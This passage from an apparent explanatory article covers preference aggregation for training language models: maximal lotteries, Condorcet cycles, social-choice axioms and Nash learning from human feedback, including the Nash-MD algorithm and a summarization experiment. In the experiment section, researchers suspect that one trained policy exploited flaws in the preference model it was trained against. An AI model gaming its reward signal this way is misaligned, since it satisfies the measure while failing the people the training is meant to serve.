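| Munos and colleagues | Reddit summaries | T5X-XL (3B) | 76% | 78% |
| Zhang and colleagues | RewardBench | Gemma-2B | 74.9% | 82.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% |

Apart from one large gain with a small base model, the differences are slight. Huang and colleagues' combination of a score and a vector did somewhat better on RewardBench 2, with 57.6% and 71.0%. These results aren't evidence about cycles, because a good enough single score could get everything right on both benchmarks. RewardBench pairs a better response with a worse one, and RewardBench 2 mostly tests picking the best of four. Any gains the vector models made on them must have come from something other than modelling cycles,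 such as easier training.

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The vector model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, and the Bradley–Terry model between 50.0% and 62.9%. Any ranking must get at least one comparison in a cycle of three wrong, so a model that uses a single score cannot exceed 67%, though Zhang and colleagues liken the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing. The experiment shows that vectors can learn cycles when the data are full of them.

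The designs also differ in how much computation they need. To compare K responses with one another, a judge that takes two at a time has to process K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or twice that if it processes each pair in both orders to remove position bias. For 64 responses, using both orders requires 4,032 runs of the network. A reward model or a vector model needs only 64 runs, one for each response, and the remaining arithmetic is trivial. The difference matters most for training methods that estimate each response's win rate against many others. Munos and colleagues avoid most of this computation by comparing only two responses to a prompt at a time.

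## What is a maximal lottery?

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. For a single prompt with a fixed list of candidate responses, it is the equilibrium that Nash learning is designed to find. Computing it requires only the population's pairwise preferences.

### Definition and existence

Take a prompt with n candidate responses, and let M be the table of their majority margins, so that M(y, y′) is the margin of y over y′. Swapping two responses reverses the sign of their margin, and every response has a margin of zero against itself. A lottery p assigns a probability p(y) to each response. If one policy draws its response from p and another draws from q, the first has an average margin over the second of

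pᵀMq = Σ p(y) M(y, y′) q(y′),

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. The lottery p is maximal if pᵀMq ≥ 0 for every lottery q. It is enough to check this against opponents who always give the same response, because the margin against a mixture is an average of the margins against its parts. That leaves n conditions, one for each response y′:

Σ p(y) M(y, y′) ≥ 0, summing over y.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the only maximal lottery is the one that always picks it, because that lottery beats every other lottery on average.

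The minimax theorem guarantees that some lottery meets all n conditions, even without a Condorcet winner. Let v be the highest average margin that the first player can guarantee. The game is symmetric, so the second player can guarantee the same margin, which holds the first player to −v. By the theorem, v = −v, so v is zero. A lottery that guarantees the first player an average margin of zero is maximal by definition.

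All the conditions are linear in the probabilities, so a computer can find the lottery by linear programming. The program is to choose p and v so as to maximize v, subject to

Σ p(y) M(y, y′) ≥ v for every y′, Σ p(y) = 1, and p(y) ≥ 0 for every y.

The time this takes grows polynomially with n. That makes it practical for a list of candidates, but a language model can write far too many responses to list.

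*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes a way to approach the lottery without a full table of margins. The process uses an urn of balls, each labeled with a response. In each round, a randomly chosen person draws two balls, picks the response they prefer, and relabels the other ball to match. Occasionally, someone gives a random ball a random label, because otherwise one label would eventually take over the urn. A response gains balls on average when it beats the urn's current mixture, and loses them when the mixture beats it. Brandl and Brandt prove that with enough balls and rare enough random relabeling, the winning responses follow a distribution close to a maximal lottery in the long run.

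### When the lottery is unique

If two people disagree about which of two responses is better, every lottery over the two is maximal. There can be more than one maximal lottery only when the margins contain a tie or a similar coincidence. Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton proved in 1997 that there is exactly one maximal lottery if the number of people is odd and nobody is indifferent between two responses.

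With an odd number of people, there is only one maximal lottery because every margin between two different responses is odd. Let S be the set of responses that at least one maximal lottery uses. An average of maximal lotteries is also maximal, so some maximal lottery p uses all of S. Any maximal lottery must tie with p, which requires it to tie with every response in S. Its probabilities therefore solve linear equations whose coefficients are the margins within S. These margins form a skew-symmetric table with odd numbers off the diagonal. If such a table has an even number of rows, its determinant is odd and therefore nonzero. So if S had an even number of responses, the only solution would be zero, which is not a lottery. S must therefore have an odd number of responses, and leaving one out gives a table with a nonzero determinant. The equations then fix the ratios between the probabilities,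 so there is only one maximal lottery, and it uses an odd number of responses.

Ties are common in small groups with an even number of people, and they can result in more than one maximal lottery. In *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, Rivest and Shen (2010) simulated elections with 100 voters and five candidates and found a unique maximal lottery 77.1% of the time. When there are several, they suggest choosing the one that spreads probability most evenly among the candidates.

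### A cycle of three

Suppose y₁ beats y₂ by a margin of a, y₂ beats y₃ by b, and y₃ beats y₁ by c, with all three margins positive. Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the probabilities. An opponent who always gives y₁ loses to y₃ and beats y₂, so the lottery needs c·p₃ ≥ a·p₂. The conditions against y₂ and y₃ are a·p₁ ≥ b·p₃ and b·p₂ ≥ c·p₁. Combining them gives

p₁ ≥ (b/a) p₃ ≥ (b/c) p₂ ≥ p₁.

The chain begins and ends with p₁, so every inequality in it must be an equality. The lottery is therefore

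(p₁, p₂, p₃) = (b, c, a) / (a + b + c).

Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which can have odd results. Suppose ten people have these rankings:

| People | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
| 2 | y₂ | y₃ | y₁ |
| 4 | y₃ | y₁ | y₂ |

Eight of the ten prefer y₁ to y₂, six prefer y₂ to y₃, and six prefer y₃ to y₁. The margins are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the maximal lottery is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The Borda scores are 0.6 for y₁, 0.4 for y₂ and 0.5 for y₃, so a fitted reward would be highest for y₁. The maximal lottery selects y₁ only a fifth of the time, as often as y₂, even though y₁ beats y₂ by eight to two.

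The reason is the same as in rock-paper-scissors, where counting rock's win over scissors double raises the share of paper. Here the large win of y₁ over y₂ raises the probability of y₃, which beats y₁, but not the probability of y₁ itself. The lottery includes y₁ only to deter an opponent from always giving y₂, and a small probability of y₁ is enough because it beats y₂ so heavily.

However, the lottery only ties with y₁. Its average margin over y₁ is 0.2 × 0 − 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0, so people are evenly split between the two policies. The lottery does better in the worst case, since y₃ beats y₁ by six to four and nothing beats the lottery. Someone who cared more about the average win rate against the three responses would have good reason to choose y₁.

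### Repeated discovery

Germain Kreweras first described maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in depth in 1984. The political scientists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover arrived at the same idea independently in 1992, as did Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton in 1993. Economists still use the name "bipartisan set" for the alternatives that the lottery can select.

Rivest and Shen rediscovered the maximal lottery by asking when one voting system is better than another. They let two systems choose winners from the same ballots and award each system a point for every voter who prefers its winner. No system can beat the maximal lottery on average. But when there is no Condorcet winner and no tie, any candidate a deterministic system picks loses to some other candidate.

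In machine learning, the idea came from the dueling bandits problem, which Yisong Yue and others formulated in 2009. A learner repeatedly chooses two options and finds out only which one wins. For example, a search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods on one page and infer from the clicks which method users prefer. Most early algorithms assumed that a Condorcet winner existed. Others looked for the option with the highest Borda score or for the Copeland winner, which beats the most other options.

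Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, instead proposed the von Neumann winner, a randomized policy that has at least an even chance of beating any other policy. Their learner sees some context before each duel, such as information about the user, and chooses among policies that map contexts to actions. Its regret is the total margin, over all rounds, by which the best single policy would have beaten its choices. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, no policy beats the learner's choices on average in the long run. Their first algorithm achieves this by running two copies of a standard bandit method against each other, but it needs time and memory proportional to the number of policies. Two others need time and memory that grow only with the logarithm of that number, provided they can call a routine that solves classification problems.

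Later work exploited the fact that the winner may give positive probability to only a few options. Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, describes a 2016 method whose regret over T rounds grows roughly as √(sT), where s is the number of options with positive probability in the winner. This rate does not depend on the total number of options.

Researchers have also used maximal lotteries to evaluate AI systems. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Lanctot, Larson and colleagues treat each task as a voter that ranks the systems. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) computes lotteries over models from pairwise comparisons.

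### Margins or majorities

Kreweras, along with Laffond and his coauthors in 1993, used only the direction of each majority, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1 whatever its size. Fishburn allowed a family of payoffs that includes both this version and the one based on margins. The payoff in Nash learning is the population preference, (1 + M) / 2, so without a KL penalty its equilibrium is the maximal lottery based on margins.

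For the ten people above, the lottery on majority signs is an even mixture. *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* (Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, 2018) gives a more extreme example with 100 people, where 49 rank C above A above B, 48 rank A above B above C, and 3 rank B above C above A. The majorities form a cycle, so the lottery on signs gives B a third of the time, although 97 of the 100 people prefer A to B. The lottery on margins gives B 4% of the time, A 2% and C 94%.

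Brandl, Brandt and Stricker also prove that the lottery on signs can be inefficient. In one case with five people and nine alternatives, it gives all nine the same probability, but moving probability from three of them to another three would give all five people a better lottery. The lottery on margins is always efficient. In the paper's simulations, however, the lottery on signs was never inefficient, so such cases seem to be rare.

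The lottery on signs needs less information because it depends only on which response wins each comparison. It is also harder for a single person to manipulate. But it is very sensitive to estimation errors near a tie. If a preference model estimates a population preference at 0.501 when the true value is 0.499, the payoff based on signs changes from −1 to 1, while the margin changes by only 0.004.

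### Two kinds of consistency

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, show that two axioms are enough to single out the lottery on margins.

Population consistency requires that if two separate groups would choose the same lottery, the combined group should choose it too. For example, if a developer collects comparisons in two countries and each country's data lead to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the pooled data should lead to the same lottery. The maximal lottery satisfies this requirement because the combined group's margins are a weighted average of the two groups' margins, so if pᵀMq is at least zero in both groups, it is at least zero in the combined group.

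No rule that must name a single response can satisfy this axiom and always choose a Condorcet winner when there is one. Suppose six people form a cycle, with two holding each of the rankings of Ana, Ben and Chloe, and the rule picks A. In a second group of three people, two rank A above C above B and one ranks C above A above B, so A is the Condorcet winner and the rule picks A again. But in the combined group of nine, C beats both A and B by five to four, so the rule must pick C, which violates the axiom. If the rule had picked B or C for the first group, the same construction would work with the labels changed. The maximal lottery avoids this conflict because it is an even mixture for the first group and A for the second, so the axiom doesn't apply.

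Composition consistency concerns clones, which are responses that everyone ranks next to one another. Suppose the ten people see two versions of y₃ that differ by a comma, and seven of them prefer the first version. The axiom requires y₁ and y₂ to keep their probabilities of 0.2, and the two versions to split the remaining 0.6 in the same proportions as if they were the only options. A majority prefers the first version, so it gets all of the 0.6.

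Borda scores fail this test. If four identical copies replace y₃, the average win rates become 0.48 for y₁, 0.52 for y₂ and 0.50 for each copy of y₃. y₂ moves from last place to first, and y₁ from first to last. Dudík and colleagues argue that this matters in machine learning because a large class of policies may contain many that behave identically.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved that a probabilistic voting rule satisfies both axioms if and only if it returns the maximal lotteries. They assume that the rule treats all voters alike, responds continuously to changes in their preferences, almost always returns a single lottery, and follows a unanimous preference between two alternatives. Population consistency is also the reason to use plain margins rather than other measures of a majority's size. If the game used the cube of each margin, its equilibrium would still satisfy composition consistency,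 but it could violate population consistency because the cubes for a combined group are not the average of the two groups' cubes.

Lanctot and colleagues compared maximal lotteries with nine other well-known rules and found that only maximal lotteries satisfy population consistency, resist clones and always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists.

### An escape from Arrow's theorem

A second characterization starts from Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, which concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. Arrow imposed two conditions on these rules. Pareto optimality requires the group to prefer A to B if everyone does. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the group's preference between A and B to depend only on how people compare those two. Borda scores violate independence, as in the earlier five-person example, where dropping C reversed the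 order of A and B. Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship satisfies both.

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) lets the group choose among lotteries and drops the requirement that its preferences be transitive. Exactly one rule then meets the remaining conditions and treats everyone equally. Under this rule, the group prefers lottery p to lottery q if a random person is more likely to prefer a draw from p to a draw from q than the reverse. The maximal lotteries are those to which the group prefers no other lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) applies this theorem to language models.

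The paper illustrates the result with 100 delegates who have four proposals for dividing a budget. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10, so the mixture is one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C, much as in the ten-person case. The delegates can treat these fractions as shares of the money and blend the proposals instead of picking one at random. The fourth proposal, D, gets no weight, and withdrawing it doesn't change the mixture.

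Independence here means that the group's preference between A and B doesn't change with the other options available, but B's probability still can. Two of Ana, Ben and Chloe prefer A to B, so the lottery always picks A when those are the only options. Adding C completes the cycle and raises B's probability from zero to one third. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) uses this case to show that the lottery lacks regularity, the property that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely.

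The theorem also depends on how individuals compare lotteries. Each person must prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better outcome, regardless of how much better it is. Suppose a user finds A slightly better than B, while C is dangerous advice. By this standard, the user prefers a 51% chance of A and a 49% chance of C to B for certain, which few people would. Brandl and Brandt prove that this standard is unavoidable if people may rank the alternatives in any order. If people compare lotteries by expected utility instead, Arrow's conditions are compatible with equal treatment only when everyone sorts the alternatives into two grades, such as acceptable and unacceptable. The rule is then approval voting.

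A third argument for the lottery comes from research on metric distortion, which treats voters and candidates as points in a space and assumes that voters prefer nearer candidates. A voting rule uses only the voters' rankings, and its distortion is the largest possible ratio of the voters' average distance from its choice to their average distance from the best candidate. According to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026), a maximal lottery has a distortion of 3, and earlier rules with lower distortion all mixed a maximal or nearly maximal lottery with some other rule.

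### Manipulation and near-copies

The formula for a cycle of three implies that a response can lose probability when it gains support. Suppose that one of the four people who rank y₃ first originally ranked y₁ last. With that original ranking, only seven people preferred y₁ to y₂, and the lottery was (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). When that person moves y₁ above y₂, the lottery becomes (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The probability of y₁ falls even though one person ranks it higher and nobody ranks it lower. Voting theorists call this a failure of monotonicity.

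The same example shows how to manipulate the lottery. If that person still thinks y₁ is the worst response but pretends to prefer it to y₂, the probability of their favorite, y₃, rises from 50% to 60%.

Allan Gibbard's work in 1977 implies that every efficient rule can be manipulated except random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and chooses their favorite. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) illustrates a drawback of random dictatorship with a case in which it chooses A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, although A is the clear winner. The maximal lottery would choose A every time.

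Brandl, Brandt and Stricker show that when there is a Condorcet winner, no single person can become more likely to get a response they prefer by misreporting their preferences. If every response loses to another by majority and every possible ranking has at least one supporter, somebody can always manipulate the maximal lottery computed from majority margins. A rater who sees only two responses at a time would find it hard to know which lie would help, though a coordinated group might work it out.

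Near-copies are a subtler problem than exact clones. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-copy can change the lottery, however close the copy is. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, so the lottery always gives y₁. If we add a version of y₂ with one word changed, and 50.1% prefer it to each of the originals, the lottery always gives the new version instead. An even closer copy can have the same effect if the majorities are narrow enough.

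The jump matters less than it seems, because it happens only when the population is almost indifferent between a response and its copy. When the original lottery is unique, adding a close enough copy barely changes the probabilities of the other responses, so any abrupt switch is between the two copies.

Scores can also be made less sensitive to paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley–Terry fit that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies nearest to it. A group of paraphrases then has about as much influence as a single response, and adding another hardly changes the scores. But the developer has to choose how to measure the distance between responses, and the protection depends on how good that measure is.

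### How often the lottery randomizes

Brandl, Brandt and Stricker drew 100,000 sets of rankings at random for each combination of group size and number of alternatives. They treated every way of distributing the people among the possible rankings as equally likely. With 501 people, the lottery on margins came out as follows:

| Alternatives | Always gives one | Mixes three | Mixes five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
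| 5 | 75.2% | 24.5% | 0.3% |
| 11 | 48.3% | 43.9% | 7.8% |
| 21 | 30.9% | 47.8% | 21.3% |

Even with 21 alternatives, the lottery gave positive probability to fewer than three on average. Random rankings of this kind probably overstate the mixing, because real electorates have Condorcet winners more often. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig cite a simulation with 15 voters whose preferences depend on their position in a political space. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% with 50. None of these simulations used language model responses, and such responses may be more numerous and closer in quality than candidates in an election.

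Even when there is no Condorcet winner, a simpler rule such as Borda may do nearly as well as the maximal lottery. Rivest and Shen placed 100 voters and five candidates at random on a sphere, had voters prefer nearer candidates, and repeated this 10,000 times. A Condorcet winner existed in 64.3% of the elections. In 89% of the elections, the Borda winner was one of the candidates the maximal lottery could select, and the lottery has no advantage on average against any such candidate. Over all the elections, voters preferred the lottery's winner to the Borda winner by an average margin of only 0.25 percentage points.

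## How does Nash learning from human feedback work?

A linear program can find the maximal lottery only for a list of candidate responses. Nash learning from human feedback instead trains the model to be the lottery, so sampling a response from the model means drawing from the lottery. Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, introduced the method in 2023.

Earlier that year, *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) showed how to find a von Neumann winner with algorithms built for ordinary rewards. In its setting, an agent makes a series of decisions, and a person compares two complete runs. The method gives each of two players a copy of the agent's environment. The player whose run the person prefers earns a reward of 1, and the other earns 0. If the preference depends only on how the runs end, each player can use an existing algorithm for problems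 in which the rewards change from round to round. Running two such algorithms against each other shrinks the duality gap. If their regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, halving the gap takes four times as many rounds.

Writing fits this description, because a run ends with a complete text. But the computationally efficient versions assume a manageable number of states or a linear structure, and a language model's states are all possible texts. Munos and colleagues pursued the same goal with an algorithm suited to neural networks.

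### The objective

Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a random person prefers a response from π to a response from π′, averaged over prompts. The method looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

In this preference game, the first player receives P(π ≻ π′) and the second receives 1 − P(π ≻ π′). A policy can treat each prompt separately, so the problem splits into one game per prompt. Halpern and colleagues note that the solution is the maximal lottery for a fixed prompt with a finite list of candidates and no penalty.

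This identity needs a rule for ties. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves it for the payoff

P(y ≻ y′) + ½ P(y ∼ y′),

where P(y ∼ y′) is the share of people who are indifferent. The half point matters even if everyone has a strict preference between different responses, because both players can give the same response. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B. If two identical responses scored zero, the max-min policy would give A only 40% of the time. With the half point, it always gives A.

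Comparison data usually record forced choices. *Jackpot!* shows that these produce the right payoff if indifferent raters are equally likely to pick either response, and recommends randomizing the order in case they tend to pick the first. Discarding ties can give a different payoff. If 10% of people prefer A, 5% prefer B and the rest are indifferent, the majority margin is 0.05, but it becomes one third when ties are discarded. When majority preferences form a cycle, that error can change the lottery.

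Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects the diversity of human preferences better than a reward-maximizing policy does. In their example, three groups each care about only one pair of responses:

| Share of people | Preference |
|---|---|
| 30% | y₂ over y₁ |
| 35% | y₁ over y₃ |
| 35% | y₃ over y₂ |

The equilibrium gives y₁ and y₂ 35% of the time each and y₃ 30% of the time. A policy that maximizes a fitted score with no penalty always gives y₁. Unlike that policy, the equilibrium changes smoothly with the sizes of the groups, though not in an obvious way. If the three groups were equal, each response would have a probability of one third. Here the group that favors y₃ over y₂ is larger than a third, yet the probability of y₃ drops to 30%.

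*Jackpot!* also reports a small training test. Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model from Google, had to name a favorite color out of red, green and blue, and was trained on the preferences of simulated voters, which formed a cycle. After self-play training, the model named each color about a third of the time, while reward-based training made it settle on a single color. The test is little evidence of how well the method works on ordinary text, because there were only three possible answers and the self-play procedure made a tenth of each batch an even sample of them.

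### Adding a penalty

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for much the same reasons as in RLHF, and because developers may want to stay close to a policy they know to be safe. Both players pay the penalty:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ μ) + τ KL(π′ ‖ μ).

The number τ sets the strength of the penalty, as β did in RLHF. The two players' payoffs still add up to one, so a policy's payoff against itself is one half.

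The KL penalty makes the equilibrium unique. Without it, a player's payoff is linear in that player's policy, so several policies can be equally good replies to the same opponent. The penalty is strictly convex, so there is exactly one best reply to each opponent. If two different policies, π₁ and π₂, were both equilibria, π₂ would get a payoff below one half against π₁, because the only best reply to π₁ is π₁ itself. Likewise, π₁ would get less than one half against π₂. But the two payoffs must add up to one, so there can't be two equilibria.

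The formula for the equilibrium follows from the solution to the RLHF problem. Against a fixed opponent π′, a player maximizes an average score minus a KL penalty, where the score of y is its win rate P(y ≻ π′). The best reply is therefore proportional to μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π′) / τ). At the equilibrium, the policy is the best reply to itself, so

π(y) = μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / τ) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy appears on both sides, so an algorithm has to find it step by step. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, call this regularized Nash policy a quantal response equilibrium, an economists' term for an equilibrium between players who choose better actions more often but not always. They list several later algorithms that aim for the same policy.

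With only two responses, the equation simplifies to

π(y) / π(y′) = [μ(y) / μ(y′)] · exp((P(y ≻ y′) − ½) / τ).

If μ gives both responses equal probability and 60% of people prefer y, the policy gives y 73% of the time at τ = 0.1 and more than 99.99% of the time at τ = 0.01. If only 50.1% prefer y, the policy gives y 52.5% of the time at τ = 0.01, whereas the maximal lottery always gives y.

The penalty thus smooths out the jumps that maximal lotteries make near a tie. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) use penalized games to choose among AI systems for a given task. They prove that, for a broad class of penalties, the equilibrium moves at most in proportion to a change in the payoffs. The bound loosens as the penalty weakens.

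In a cycle, the penalty pulls the mixture toward the reference policy. Take the cycle among Ana, Ben and Chloe, where each majority is two thirds, and suppose the reference policy favors A:

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Equilibrium, τ = 0.1 | 47.5% | 17.4% | 35.2% |
| Equilibrium, τ = 0.01 | 33.6% | 31.0% | 35.4% |
| Maximal lottery | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

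*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) describes the maximal lottery as the equilibrium in the limit of no regularization. If there are several maximal lotteries, the policy approaches the one with the smallest KL divergence from μ. This is because the policy can't win more than half its comparisons against any maximal lottery, so it gets its guaranteed payoff of one half only if its KL penalty is no larger than that lottery's.

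That guarantee also limits how badly the policy can lose. An opponent q wins at most

½ + τ [KL(q ‖ μ) − KL(π ‖ μ)]

of the comparisons. With τ = 0.008, the value that Munos and colleagues used, an opponent whose KL divergence from μ is larger by 10 can win at most 58%. The limit says little about opponents that are very far from μ.

### Which axioms survive the penalty

The regularized Nash policy gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce, so it does not always pick a Condorcet winner. It also violates what Shi and colleagues call Smith consistency, the requirement that the equilibrium use only responses in the Smith set.

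How much this matters depends on μ and τ. Suppose everyone prefers y to y′, but the reference policy μ gives y′ a thousand times as often as y. The trained policy still gives y′ 87% of the time at τ = 0.1, but almost never at τ = 0.01.

Population consistency still holds if both groups share the same μ and τ. At the equilibrium, log(π(y) / μ(y)) equals P(y ≻ π) / τ plus a constant. If π satisfies this equation with each group's win rates, it also satisfies it with the combined group's win rates, which are a weighted average of the two. Independence of irrelevant alternatives also still holds, in the sense that comparing two policies requires only μ and people's preferences among the responses those policies use.

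The policy is only partly composition-consistent. Exact copies of a response do no harm if they split the original's reference probability. But the split between near-copies depends on how much probability other responses get. Suppose μ gives two versions of a response equal probability, 70% of people prefer the first, and τ = 0.1. If these are the only options, the policy picks the first version 88% of the time. If other responses take up 40% of the policy's probability, the first version gets only 77% of the remaining 60%, because the two versions are compared with each other less often. The maximal lottery would always pick the first version over the second.

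Ma and colleagues credit Korkmaz with proving that the KL-regularized equilibrium satisfies independence, population consistency, a modified form of Pareto optimality and approximate strategy-proofness. They caution that these results do not generally hold for other penalties. Approximate strategy-proofness makes sense because one person among n can change any population preference by at most 1/n. By an argument like Ma and colleagues' stability proof, this person can shift at most 1/(2nτ) of the policy's probability. For 1,000 people and τ = 0.01, the limit is five percentage points.

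### The Nash-MD algorithm

Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, a form of mirror descent that changes probabilities by multiplying them. It starts from a policy such as μ and repeats two steps, with a step size η that shrinks over time.

1. Mix the current policy πₜ with the reference policy to obtain an opponent νₜ, where νₜ(y) is proportional to πₜ(y)^(1 − ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Raise the probability of responses that do well against this opponent, so that πₜ₊₁(y) is proportional to νₜ(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ νₜ)).

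The first step forms a geometric mixture of the policy and μ by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities. This applies the penalty by pulling the policy toward μ.

We can follow two updates on the cycle above, with τ = 0.1. Munos and colleagues set η = 2 / (τ(t + 2)), counting t from zero, so the first opponent is the reference policy. In the second update, the reference policy has a weight of two thirds in the mixture.

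| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First opponent | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Win rate against it | 50.0% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| Policy after one update | 54.9% | 9.4% | 35.7% |
| Second opponent | 59.4% | 15.9% | 24.7% |
| Win rate against it | 48.5% | 44.2% | 57.3% |
| Policy after two updates | 51.4% | 10.3% | 38.3% |

C's probability rises first, because C beats A and the reference policy mostly gives A. B's probability falls at first, then begins to recover as C becomes more common, because B beats C. Further updates bring the policy to the equilibrium of 47.5%, 17.4% and 35.2%.

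Munos and colleagues prove that after T updates

KL(π\* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)),

where π\* is the regularized Nash policy. The proof follows the distance to π\* through one update and shows that

KL(π\* ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π\* ‖ πₜ) + 2η².

The factor that shrinks the distance comes from mixing with μ. The update adds an error of at most 2η², plus η times the amount by which π\*'s payoff against νₜ falls short of one half. The second term is never positive, because π\*'s payoff is at least one half against every opponent. The error would not disappear with a constant η, so η has to decrease over time.

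The bound is very loose in the example. The distance falls from 0.063 to 0.032 after one update and 0.023 after two, but the bound after two updates is 267. The bound takes more than 12,000 updates to drop below the starting distance. It also grows quickly as the penalty weakens. For τ = 0.008, it is 12.5 after 10,000 updates, which allows the policy to be far from equilibrium.

The theorem nevertheless has two practical advantages. It guarantees last-iterate convergence, which means the final policy itself converges and developers can use it. Fictitious play, an older method in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past policies, guarantees only that the average converges, and storing many copies of a language model takes a lot of memory. The theorem's bound also does not depend on the smallest probability in μ, which is tiny for long texts.

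### Training a language model

The exact algorithm updates the probability of every possible response, so Munos and colleagues also developed a policy-gradient version, Nash-MD-PG. In each step, it

1. draws a prompt,
2. samples a response y from the current policy and a response y′ from the opponent,
3. asks the preference model for P(y ≻ y′), and
4. moves the network's parameters in the direction ∇ log π(y) · [P(y ≻ y′) − ½ − τ log(π(y) / μ(y))].

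The step makes y more likely when the bracket is positive. If y wins 70% of the time and τ = 0.008, the bracket stays positive until the policy produces y about e²⁵ times as often as the reference policy does. Subtracting ½ reduces the noise in the step without changing its average direction, and avoids training a separate network to estimate a baseline. If people can judge the responses immediately, their choices can replace the preference model.

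The opponent is again a geometric mixture, but developers now choose the weight α of the reference policy. At α = 0 the policy plays against itself (self-play), and at α = 1 it learns only to beat the reference policy. Sampling whole responses from the mixture is impractical, so the program mixes the two models' predictions one token at a time, which produces a somewhat different distribution. The convergence theorem does not cover this distribution or the use of single gradient steps on a neural network.

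A second variant, Nash-EMA-PG, uses an idea from fictitious play. Its opponent is a network whose parameters are a moving average of past parameters. Averaging parameters differs from averaging policies, but it needs only one extra copy of the model.

### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues tested these methods on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. All the policies started from the same model, which had learned from example summaries and served as the reference policy. They trained each policy for 10,000 steps. The RLHF baseline learned from a reward model, and the Nash methods learned from a preference model of the same size. PaLM 2 Large, a much larger Google model, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each comparison.

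The second column below gives the share of comparisons in which PaLM 2 preferred each Nash-MD-PG policy to the RLHF baseline. The last column gives each policy's payoff against the same baseline, including the penalty, according to the preference model used in training.

| Weight of the reference policy, α | PaLM 2 | Training model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | 74.1% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 76.9% |
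| 0.25 | 51.9% | 75.2% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 74.4% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 66.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 45.0% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 34.0% |
| 1 (reference policy only) | 14.8% | 16.7% |

The PaLM 2 figures have a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, so self-play roughly tied with RLHF. Mixing in a small share of the reference policy seems to help, but the results rise and fall between α = 0.125 and α = 0.375 by more than that margin would explain. These swings may come from variation between training runs, in which case the best of the eight results probably overstates the benefit.

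Self-play did far better when judged by the preference model it was trained on than when judged by PaLM 2. The penalty may account for part of the gap, but some of the improvement was probably specific to that preference model.

The policy with α = 1 was trained only to beat the reference policy, yet it did so less often than any other trained policy, 94.3% of the time compared with 99.0% for RLHF. Munos and colleagues suspect that it exploited flaws in the preference model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the preference model also gave it the lowest payoff against the reference policy. The reference policy may have been too weak an opponent, since a policy that already wins nearly every comparison gets little information about how to improve.

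The policy with α = 0.125 beat all 13 others, including the Nash-EMA-PG policies, so it was a Condorcet winner among them. Three of the others formed a cycle. PaLM 2 preferred RLHF to self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play to one of the averaged Nash-EMA-PG policies 51.2% of the time, and that policy to RLHF 51.0% of the time. All three results are within the margin of error of a tie.

Munos and colleagues state that the experiment was not meant to show that one method is better than another. They say a fair comparison is difficult because RLHF and Nash learning rely on different learned models, whose quality also affects the results. They did not try to optimize the training settings thoroughly, and they used PaLM 2 in place of human judges.

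## When do the Nash policy and the reward-maximizing policy coincide?

Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy and the reward-maximizing policy are the same whenever the response with the highest fitted score is also the Condorcet winner. With a penalty they usually differ, but much of the difference arises because the two methods measure success in different units.

### With a Condorcet winner

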